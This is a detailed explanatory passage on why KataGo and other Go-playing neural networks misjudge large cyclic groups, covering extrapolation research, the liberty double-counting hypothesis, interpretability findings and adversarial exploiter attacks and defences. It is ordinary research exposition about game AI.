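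Self-play is also worse at correcting overestimates than single-agent training. An agent that plays alone and overrates an action will try it, receive less than it expected, and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such overestimation can even be a useful form of exploration. In self-play, when the network overrates a position for Black, it also underrates it for White, so White avoids the position and the mistake can persist. An exploiter playing White seeks out such positions.

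A search can repeat the same value error many times. Averaging 1,000 estimates would reduce independent random errors of 0.5 to about 0.016, but the average is still wrong by 0.5 if every estimate misjudges the same feature of the board. KataGo partly corrects for this during play. When its search finds that the network misjudges a local sequence of moves in one part of the tree, KataGo adjusts the network's values after similar sequences elsewhere. This made it 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 54% to 59% of games against the uncorrected version. So even a very strong network makes the same mistakes repeatedly. The correction works only if the search gets far enough in at least one branch to discover the mistake.

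### What networks predict far from their data

Training doesn't directly constrain the network's value estimate for a position missing from the data. The network still computes that estimate from the patterns it has learned, so the estimate isn't random. Researchers have proposed two general accounts of what such estimates look like.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Outside the range of the training data, their predictions soon followed straight lines. Suppose a network learns *y* = *x*² from values of *x* between −1 and 1. If it continued past 1 with the curve's slope at that point, it would predict 5 for *x* = 3 instead of 9.

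Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to their networks' predictions along directions leading away from the data, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation for networks of various sizes and training settings. Their proof covers only two-layer networks in the idealised case of infinitely wide layers.

Straight-line extrapolation could make a value estimate extremely confident. KataGo calculates a raw score, which can be any number, and then converts it to a probability. In a simplified version where a single score represents the log-odds of winning, a score of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 99%. If an unfamiliar position doubled that score, the probability would be 99.99%.

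Every point on a Go board is black, white or empty, so positions can't move arbitrarily far from the training data in the way that numbers can, but they can combine familiar features in new ways. Xu and colleagues show that even when the correct function is linear, a network learns it reliably only if the training data varies in every direction. It can fail if one input never changes. They compare this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so that nothing in the data separates the animal from the sand.

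Whether a gap in the data causes errors also depends on how the network is built. KataGo trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 in its 2020 run, yet according to its methods page it plays at a high level on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s. Its convolutional layers apply the same calculation everywhere on the board, and local fights follow the same rules on a larger board. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that networks that process graphs can find shortest paths in larger graphs than they trained on if their design already contains the non-linear steps of the task.

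Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in larger networks for images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards one constant answer. This was close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input at all:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

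For a classifier, this means the overall frequency of each label in the training data. Kang and colleagues observed the trend on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss and with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a separate, simple model to distinguish those inputs from the training data.

One proposed explanation is that the network's layers respond strongly to patterns common in training. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants that are the same for every input. These constants produce roughly the best single answer for all inputs.

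For a Go network, that answer would be about a 50% chance of winning. Even this cautious estimate could mislead a search. A program with a 30% chance in familiar positions would prefer an unfamiliar one rated at 50%, even if that position is lost, while a program with an 80% chance would avoid it.

KataGo's estimates in the exploiter's games don't fit this pattern, because they typically stay above 99% until shortly before the capture. Kang and colleagues found exceptions too. When they altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the internal signals became stronger and the predictions moved further from the constant answer. An exploiter also looks for inputs that the network misjudges, but it can only make legal moves and cannot adjust every point on the board at will.

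Kang and colleagues also report an exception that involved no attacker. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs moved towards the constant answer when the images were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise instead. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The noisy photographs were unlike anything in the training data, but they contained a lot of one feature the network recognised.

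This suggests how both accounts could be right. An unfamiliar input that matches few learned features would produce a weak signal and an average answer, while one that strongly matches a misleading feature would produce a confident mistake. Neither group tested a game-playing network, and Kang and colleagues leave tasks that require a series of decisions to later research. In Go, one could compare the strength of KataGo's internal signals in cyclic positions it misjudges and in ordinary positions it judges correctly with equal confidence.

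## What KataGo's network gets wrong about cyclic groups

David Wu thinks KataGo's network counts the same liberties more than once when a group forms a loop. A group with many liberties is hard to capture, so overcounting them would explain why KataGo doesn't defend a ring that is about to be captured.

### Passing counts from stone to stone

A convolutional layer calculates new values for each point on the board from the old values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information moves only one point per layer, so the network needs many layers to count a long group's liberties. Wu suggests that the network learns to pass running totals along the stones. If a stone has one liberty of its own and the total arriving from the east is three, the network passes a total of four on to the west. It also passes totals from west to east, but not through enemy stones.

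For a group without branches, number the stones in order and let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the number of liberties credited to stone *i*. Each liberty is credited to one stone only, even if it touches two. After *t* steps, the totals arriving from the two sides are

$$R_t(i) = a_{i-1} + R_{t-1}(i-1), \qquad L_t(i) = a_{i+1} + L_{t-1}(i+1)$$

*R<sub>t</sub>*(*i*) and *L<sub>t</sub>*(*i*) both start at zero, and the stone's estimate for the whole group is *a<sub>i</sub>* + *R<sub>t</sub>*(*i*) + *L<sub>t</sub>*(*i*). In a branching group, before passing a total to one neighbour, each stone adds up the totals from all its other neighbours.

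Take the 18-stone black ring from the introduction, after White has surrounded it. Its only liberties are the three points of the empty column inside. Now replace one of the ring's corner stones with a white stone. Black has a chain of 17 stones with the same three liberties, and White can still capture it in the same way. The rule gives very different answers for the two positions:

| Steps | Estimate for the broken ring | Estimate for the intact ring |
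|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 36 | 3 | 12 or 13 |
| 80 | 3 | 26 or 27 |

In the chain, the totals stop at the two ends, so extra steps change nothing. The ring has no ends, so the totals keep moving around it. After 17 steps, each stone has received every other stone's liberties twice, once from each side, and further steps count the same liberties again. A network with 40 blocks of two such layers could perform at most 80 steps.

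KataGo's actual estimates don't have to grow like this, because each layer has its own parameters and later layers could stop passing totals on. But stopping early would not prevent double counting, because a rule that can count the liberties of an 18-stone chain has to run for 17 steps, and by then it has counted most of the ring's liberties twice.

A correct rule would have to track where each liberty came from. Wu compares the failure to do this to a common programming mistake, in which a program that explores connected points doesn't record which ones it has visited. Such a program is shorter and uses less memory, and it works until the points form a loop. Small loops, such as the ring around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, since a few layers can detect the whole shape and the training data contains many such loops.

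Two or three blocks in KataGo's network calculate averages and maximums over the whole board, as Wu describes in his 2019 paper, so the network does not work only from neighbour to neighbour. These values help it judge things such as who is ahead, but an average over the board does not show which liberties belong to which group.

Some of Wu's older experiments support the idea that information travels along groups in this way. He trained networks with too few layers to carry information across the board and examined their predictions of who would own each point. In a large group with one or two eyes, the networks predicted that stones near the eyes were safe, but beyond a certain distance they no longer predicted that stones in the same group would definitely live. The experiments didn't test what happens when information returns to its starting point.

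### Liberties that matter in a fight, and eyes

KataGo should not need to count ordinary liberties, because its input includes liberty counts. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studies Leela Zero instead, partly because that program has to work out liberties from the stones.

In a comment on the study, Wu argues that a strong network probably tracks "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must make a connecting move before safely playing on the other. Capturing the group then takes three moves. The network can't get that number from the literal liberty count alone, so it still has to combine information from different parts of the group.

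Wu believes that the same error affects eyes, and he recommends studying those first. Groups with two or more eyes survive in nearly all the training data, whatever surrounds them, so if the network counted a single eye twice while going around a loop, it would predict that the group is certain to live. An inflated liberty count has a less predictable effect, because a group that seems to have 27 liberties but has no eyes is still lost if the groups surrounding it all have two eyes. Double-counted eyes could explain KataGo's extreme confidence more easily than double-counted liberties, at least for loops that contain an eye.

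In the podcast interview that Go Magic published in edited form, Wu says that people are "not entirely sure" why networks misjudge loops, and he points to the rule of thumb for false eyes. That rule may cause some of the errors on loops, but it doesn't explain KataGo's losses to the exploiter. The rule makes a living two-headed dragon look dead, whereas KataGo loses because it evaluates a doomed loop as safe.

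### Why training might leave the error in place

Wu estimates that the simple counting rule gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural cases. A rule that also handled loops would use more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and barely reduce the average loss. Writing as lightvector, Wu also noted that the simple rule is often right by luck even on a large loop, because many such groups are alive anyway.

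He was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolutional networks and scarce data are the main cause, even if the details of his account are wrong. That figure does not apply to the specific claim that KataGo double-counts liberties, which he described as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which are independent programs of the AlphaZero type, and found that all of them badly misjudged cyclic groups. The weakness is therefore unlikely to come from an accident of KataGo's own training. All these programs used both convolution and self-play, so the tests do not separate the effects of the two. Wu said at the time that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues later found that their transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the weakness does not require a network that passes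 information between neighbouring points.

### Breaking the loop without changing the fight

The most direct evidence comes from pairs of positions like the two rings above. Wu edited many positions by adding or removing connections, eyes and liberties, and observed how KataGo's ownership predictions changed. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a loop, but not when one group surrounded another without connecting to itself. The error did not depend on whether the loop's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the group inside.

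These edits are also evidence against the idea that KataGo simply mistakes the inner group for dead. Wu varied whether the inner group was alive without changing who would win the capturing race, and this did not produce the error. He described the results in online discussions with a diagram, but he did not publish the full set of positions or say how often the pattern failed.

Wang and colleagues built their pairs more formally. In one artificial position, they swapped the colours of two stones, which broke a loop without changing the score, the best moves, the liberty counts or the fate of any group. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently. A general difficulty with large groups or complicated capturing races would not produce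 this difference, since both boards contain practically the same race.

The guide *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects to Wu's theory on the grounds that KataGo can solve other problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it, so miscounting those liberties cannot fully explain the error. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles such liberties when there is no large loop and fails when there is one. His reply is convincing about what triggers the error but less so about the calculation behind it, since any fault that large loops trigger would produce the same pattern.

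The loop may not have to be complete. When Pelrine analysed the exploiter's games, he found that KataGo also misjudged a group that was one stone short of a loop, and he suspected that the network already treated it as a loop. That would make sense if totals can cross a gap that Black can always close. In that case, a rule that counts along connected stones only approximates what the network does.

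Wu has suggested instead that networks accumulate many rules of thumb that almost always work. He based this on cases where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was in atari or soon would be. If he is right, there may be no single counting procedure to find, and cyclic groups would be a case where many of the rules fail together.

In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek, who started it, asked whether Wu's account was guesswork about a black box. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" He said that he and a colleague had inspected the network directly to some extent, but that much of his account was based on its outputs.

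### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for where the network begins to process looped and unlooped positions differently. Each layer of the KataGo network they attacked has 256 *channels*, and each channel holds one number, or *activation*, for every point on the board. They compared activations between the boards of each pair, and also between nine successive versions of the network on the same board. The last two versions had trained on cyclic positions.

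In the real-game pair, breaking the loop changed a few channels at layer 26 across the entire board, most noticeably two labelled M4 and K15. The same two stood out in the artificial pair, and when Wang and colleagues compared the original network with the latest retrained one on the looped board. In a third pair, where the looped group was safe anyway, the difference was fainter but still visible. In a fourth, the loop was already broken on both boards and the researchers moved an unrelated stone, and neither channel changed unusually.

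The study therefore found internal signals that respond to these loops and change when the network trains on cyclic positions, but it didn't establish what the signals represent. If M4 and K15 held a liberty count, one might expect them to change mainly on the stones of the loop. They changed everywhere, which would also fit a signal for who is winning. Such a signal would differ within each of the first two pairs because KataGo's evaluation differs, and it would stay the same within the fourth because nothing important changes. To rule this out, researchers would need a pair in which neither position has a loop but KataGo's evaluation changes just as much.

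Wang and colleagues say the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause of the error, because the latest retrained network had already diverged from the original in earlier layers. The divergence started at around layer 11 and became pronounced from layer 16, especially at layers 21 and 22.

The study of Leela Zero also used *activation patching*, on 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a stone that breaks a ladder. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it. The researchers then ran the network on the board without the stone, but copied in the activations of a single channel, number 118, from the other board. Doing this in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability to about 6%. The next most influential channel produced only 15.7%.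 This suggests that channel 118 largely determines the network's response to the ladder-breaking stone.

The equivalent test for loops would copy the activations of channels M4 and K15 from a run on a broken-loop board into a run on the intact one. If KataGo's evaluation then reflected the danger, those channels would contribute to the mistake, whereas if it barely changed, they would be a by-product. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

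Recent interpretability research on board games has mostly studied other questions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses patching and related methods to study how chess networks represent future moves, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines which layers matter for knight forks at different playing strengths. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted decision trees that predict a unit's activation from the board, then read off the rules that make it highly active. This revealed units that detect when diagonal moves become legal. The same method could test whether M4 and K15 follow loops, liberties or the expected score.

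### When both copies make the same mistake

Self-play might also record the wrong results for the few loops it does produce. This is an inference from how KataGo trains and has not been tested directly. The closest published suggestion comes from Tseng and colleagues, who remark that an opponent that reasons the same way may leave the network stuck with a faulty way of judging groups.

Suppose White could capture a black loop and win. The network rates the loop as safe, so it plays elsewhere as White and doesn't defend the loop as Black. If the loop is still there at the end, the automatic scoring gives its points to Black. The game then enters the training data as a win for Black, with those points labeled as Black's, which reinforces the network's mistake.

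If White carries out the capture in a fraction *q* of such games, and the capture always decides the result, training pushes Black's estimated chance of winning towards 1 − *q*. With *q* = 2%, the estimate approaches 98%, although Black would lose every game against correct play. More games of the same kind would only bring it closer to 98%. If the only problem were that such games are rare, additional games with correct results would gradually remove the error.

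Something similar happened in Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, where players sometimes won from lost positions because their opponents, copies of the same program, also made mistakes. But in Go, the error should often be corrected before the game ends. KataGo's search finds a capture once it is only a few moves away. Neutral points around a loop are also worth a point each to whoever fills them, so ordinary endgame moves can fill the loop's liberties. If White then captures the loop, the earlier positions of that game also receive the correct result.

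The training games that start from cyclic positions are the best available evidence on this point. KataGo plays both sides in those games too, yet its predictions improved considerably within two months, so the recorded results cannot have been mostly wrong. But Wu reported in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the improvement was largely confined to positions fairly close to the capture, and he expected it to spread to earlier positions over successive networks. Shared errors could cause this delay, because the result of an early position is reliable only once both sides can play the later ones well. It could also occur because longer sequences are harder to judge.

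The exploiter may also share some of the error, which Wang and colleagues list as one possible reason it sometimes failed to capture a loop when it had the chance.

KataGo's old game records could show how much shared errors matter. Researchers could collect the unsafe loops from games played before mid-December 2022, use a retrained network with a large search to identify those the opponent could have captured, and count how many the opponent did capture. If most were captured, the training results were largely right, but there were too few of them. If most survived, the network was also learning from wrong results.

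## Adding the missing positions to training

Since December 2022, KataGo's public run has started a small share of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic group. Wu made the change to repair the program, but it also tests the coverage explanation. More examples should help if KataGo misjudges loops because it has trained on too few of them, but should do little if its network can't represent loops at all. The network might also learn the added examples but not what they have in common. It should then beat the exploiter that inspired the examples and still lose to a new one that builds a slightly different loop.

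### The first seeded positions

The first seeded positions were hand-written and based on the original exploiter's strategy. More were added as Go players online found other loops that KataGo misjudged, which is why the share of games starting from these positions rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo already used this method for other weaknesses. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of its self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, so only a small part of the seeding involves loops.

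By December 2023, the run had produced about 872 million further rows of training data. If seeded games contribute rows in proportion to their number, a 0.08% share would give about 700,000 rows with loops, and a 0.3% share about 2.6 million. These shares are four to fifteen times the generous estimate of 0.02% for unsafe loops that arise naturally.

The original exploiter stopped winning after the seeds were added, although this took several hundred million training steps. There was no parallel run without the seeds, so the improvement could in principle have another cause.

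Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against a May 2023 KataGo network that had received five months of seeded training. The exploiter's win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

### Two more cyclic attacks

Tseng and colleagues continued from there, using the same attack method against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. Since the seeding began, that network had trained on about 3.3 times as much data as the May network. They updated the target over several months as KataGo released new networks, and called the result the continuous attack. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

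The continuous exploiter builds almost the same shape inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that seeding reduced the number of shapes that work, so the exploiter had to specialise. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game at 65,536 visits in which KataGo loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98. The exploiter completed its special shape at move 122. KataGo could still have saved the loop at move 210, but lost it at move 217.

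In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack, and from a non-cyclic one described below, to KataGo's training. The continuous exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against a network from May 2024. This repair was faster than the first, and the win rate began to fall when the new positions entered training, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another exploiter against the May 2024 network. This exploiter builds a larger, oblong loop, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the continuous exploiter. The weakness to large, oblong loops therefore predated the February repair, which did not fix it.

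Pelrine reproduced both attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The continuous attack failed more than 20 times before it worked at 512 visits, and it succeeded only when his last threat against the loop was also a valuable capture elsewhere. The attack with the larger loop worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also wanted to know whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to loops. They trained another exploiter, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new exploiter won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones at a time.

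The attack uses the "sending two, returning one" sequence. KataGo lets the exploiter capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of the superko rule. The exploiter makes a second eye for a dead group on its next turn. KataGo would gain nothing from giving up the stones even without that rule.

In one game on the project's page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It began offering two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept doing so. At move 263 the exploiter made one eye for a dead group at the top of the board. KataGo offered two stones there at move 344 and could not recapture, and three moves later the group was alive. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

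The shape is common in self-play, unlike cyclic groups, and only the superko exception is rare. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The input that marks forbidden moves covers only the current turn, and the forbidden recapture is still two moves away when KataGo offers the stones.

The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can find it, and the exploiter's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He thinks it works only when KataGo searches enough to favor taking the gift but too little to find the reply. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the exploiter can induce the decisive mistake many moves before the capture.

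Seeding should work well for this kind of error because it raises the share of training positions in which the exception matters. After the February 2024 additions, the gift exploiter won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift exploiter against the repaired network, so it is unclear whether a variant would work.

The gift attack also shows that a network can misjudge positions without losing to an exploiter that targets them. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, yet the gift exploiter won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network searched only four positions per move. The exploiter probably could not steer the game into those positions.

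### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps KataGo's run used too few positions with loops. Tseng and colleagues made them a much larger share of the training data in their second defence. Starting from the 2022 network and the original exploiter, they trained the victim until it beat the current exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved victim, and repeated this cycle nine times. The exploiter was the opponent in 18% of the victim's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

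The victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each new exploiter at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones, whose games were still in its training data. But it rarely reached 100%. In the first round, its results stopped improving after 14 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 processor). Tseng and colleagues trained it for another 47 GPU-days in the hope of a perfect record, but it still lost some games to an exploiter that a human amateur could beat almost every time.

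After the ninth defence, they trained the exploiter once more, and it won 59% of games when the victim searched with 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. They also report a 90% win rate without stating how much the victim searched.

They then trained two exploiters that had never met the intermediate victims. One started from the early version without a cyclic attack, but it still learned to attack a loop. It gets the victim to build part of the loop from *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner plays on the other. The exploiter surrounds the loop and threatens to cut a joint. The victim connects, which fills the loop's last liberty, and loses the whole loop. It could instead have captured one of many exploiter stones in atari, after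 which the attack is named.

The other exploiter begins by passing for several moves, so Tseng and colleagues call it the stalling attack. The table compares the attacks. "Further training" excludes the training of the older exploiter that each attack started from, but the total includes it.

| Attack | Victim | Exploiter's wins (victim's visits) | Further training, GPU-days | Total, GPU-days | Total as share of victim's training |
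|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, retrained | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% (512) | 1,697 | 1,861 | 6% |
| Large loop | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Ninth round | After nine defences | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
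| Atari | After nine defences | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Stalling | After nine defences | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 211 | 2,434 | 9% |

For comparison, an attacker could win half the games by training a program as strong as the victim, using roughly 100% of the victim's training compute. All these attacks used much less.

The nine rounds gave some protection. The atari and stalling attacks mostly failed once the victim searched 4,096 positions per move. But Tseng and colleagues warn that training the attacks for longer might change this, since the original exploiter also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat victims that searched deeply. The defence also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both networks searched 4,096 positions per move, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

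Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the victims took 282. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully robust if researchers could produce many more attacks, using less compute for each.

### Why one kind of loop doesn't teach the next

The exploiters from the nine rounds all used versions of the same plan. The first usually built a small living group inside the loop and got the victim to give the loop an eye. The second built a very large inner group. Later ones added kos, and the last used a small diamond of stones. To a human the differences are minor, but the victims had to learn most of these versions separately.

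Wu says in the Go Magic interview that there are too many combinations, because liberties, eyes and kos can differ in three or four groups at once. Ordinary races vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. The network doesn't generalize well enough from those races to positions where a group forms a loop.

The earlier count distinguished 54 kinds of loop. Ten further yes-or-no differences, such as whether a ko is present, would make 54 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 55,296 kinds, so a million rows of seeded data would provide about 18 rows for each. Even if the network judged 99% of these kinds correctly, it would misjudge about 550. An exploiter needs to find only one that it can bring about reliably, and after that it gains little by finding others.

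Some learning carries over to new opponents. The victims from the first four rounds became steadily better against the continuous exploiter, which they had never played, and it won only 5% of its games against the final victim. This may overstate the progress, because an exploiter trained on one network can fail against another simply by steering it badly. The ninth-round exploiter's learning also carried over. It won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits without having trained against that network.

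These results only partly support the coverage explanation. Adding loops to the data repaired KataGo's judgement of similar loops, so the lack of examples did contribute to the original failure. But the victim of the nine rounds trained on loops in almost a fifth of its games and still lost to new ones. Large loops as a whole were no longer rare for that network, so if rarity still explains its losses, it must be the rarity of particular kinds of loop, much narrower than the kinds humans distinguish.

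### A transformer network

Another possible cause is convolution, which Wu suspects makes the network count liberties twice on a loop. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every layer can combine information from distant parts of the board. The network has 16 layers and processes the board in squares of two by two points. It learned only from its own games, with none of KataGo's custom positions.

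Training took 563 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program plays about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits and better than them at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The original exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training, the exploiter used more than four times as much compute as its victim, so this attack, unlike the others, required a lot of compute. But Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack and found this the easiest of the attacks he reproduced.

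Sixteen layers might be too few to follow a long loop. In that case, the transformer should do better on small boards, where loops are shorter, but it was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board. Tseng and colleagues also built a position on an 11 by 11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, but the estimate fell to 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the loop. More search lowered the estimate for the intact loop to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would solve the problem.

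They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It lost to the exploiter that had trained against the transformer, so the exploiter was not relying on a peculiarity of transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust. The weakness appeared early in training in both networks and showed no sign of fading.

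The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, though convolution may make it worse. The test doesn't identify the cause, because the two designs shared the learning method as well as the self-play data. A more informative experiment would train transformers with and without seeded loops, then train a new exploiter against each.

The transformer was trained without seeding. When Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger opening against it, it made an early mistake and never recovered. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added positions from the opening to their training. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the transformer won. The coverage explanation predicts this weakness, but the example is a single game, and the transformer had also trained far less than KataGo.

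### Training on a single problem

KataGo has also trained on a single position and its variations, so the network hardly had to generalize from one kind of position to another. The position is the 120th problem in Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713. It fills the whole board and is often considered the hardest Go problem ever composed. It contains a *hanezeki*, in which one player has more than a dozen stones in atari, but the opponent would lose a larger capturing race by taking them at the wrong time.

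KataGo failed on the problem, as other programs did, until Wu trained it on positions from the problem for a week in 2019, using 28 GPUs. Jane Street reports that he began with a network that was already strong. Of the games that started from the problem, about a sixth began at its initial position, and the rest began at later points in human solutions and in lines that KataGo had preferred. The training included no information about which moves or results humans believed to be correct. Because solving the problem requires finding the best score, not just a win, KataGo set the komi in each game close to its estimate of the fair value, so that a single point could decide the result.

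KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that humans had found over many years of study, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days of training. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but with the new moves KataGo predicted that White would win by one or two. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves.

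Self-play can therefore teach a network to handle a very strange and difficult position if enough games start there. But the choice of starting positions relied on a lot of human knowledge, and Wu did not test whether KataGo would have found the same moves from the initial position alone. In a few lines, the network's estimates were still far off, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Volunteers later continued the training for months and found further improvements. No exploiter was searching for the remaining mistakes, so this success is not comparable to a successful defence against cyclic attacks.

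A project on 9 by 9 boards had a similar outcome. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for several months on games from many different starting positions. The network became much stronger at 9 by 9 than KataGo's main networks, but Wu says in the Go Magic interview that many side variations in the opening book he built with it still have doubtful evaluations.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

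The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. They did not test a larger design that KataGo released the same month, because doing so would have required changes to their attack software. KataGo has since released several stronger networks, including the transformers it now uses.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the general problem unsolved and expects some combination of a large loop and unusual surroundings to defeat the network. The ratings on KataGo's website don't show whether he is right, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which don't aim to build loops. The result for Tseng and colleagues' transformer is also an unreliable guide, since that network never trained on seeded loops, while the KataGo run has included them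 since 2022. Testing the new networks against the old exploiters would not be enough, because the May 2024 network also beat the old exploiters and then lost to a new one that took only 293 GPU-days of further training.

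## Whether training on human games widens coverage

Wu could add cyclic positions to KataGo's training only after someone noticed that the program misjudged them. Human games might also fill gaps that nobody has found yet. People play in many styles and often badly, so their games should contain positions that strong copies of one program never reach. *SCC* (2020), which describes a program for the video game StarCraft II, similarly argues that human records contain varied strategies that are extremely hard to learn from scratch.

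Developers have used human games in three ways:

- to train the network before self-play begins;
- to penalise the network throughout self-play for departing from human choices;
- to supply starting positions for self-play games.

### AlphaGo's human games

To build DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*) first trained a network to predict the moves in 160,000 games by strong amateurs on the KGS server. They then copied the network and trained the copy for a day in about 1.3 million games against its own earlier versions. This second stage used no human games, so human play could affect it only through the copy's initial parameters.

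The copy improved by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had learned from human games. Yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when its tree search took move probabilities from the original. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, while training to win favours the single best move. If so, one day of self-play removed much of the variety that the network had learned from human games.

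The training data for AlphaGo's value network kept some of the variety of human games. The researchers generated over 30 million games for it. In each, a network trained to imitate human players played both sides up to a randomly chosen turn, the program made one random legal move, and an improved version of the network finished the game. The researchers kept only the position right after the random move and the game's result. The value network therefore learned to predict the results of stronger play from positions largely determined by human style.

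This data probably covered more of the game than ordinary self-play would have, but one random stone isn't enough to build a large loop. The results also depended on the improved network's play, so if that network couldn't capture or defend a certain kind of group, the value network learned from wrong results.

Silver and colleagues had first tried to train the value network on the human games. The network memorised the games' results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on the generated positions instead, the errors were 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data. The human collection contains 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 results, because all the positions in a game share one result. Human games are therefore a better source of positions than of value targets.

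### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the two programs also had different networks. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. The final, larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above that older AlphaGo.

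AlphaGo Master allows a closer comparison. It had the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89 games to 11. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because Master also used hand-written board features and fast simulated games to evaluate positions.

Neither match measured coverage, because both programs chose moves for their strength, not to steer the opponent into unfamiliar positions. KataGo's games against other strong programs likewise didn't reveal its weakness to cyclic attacks.

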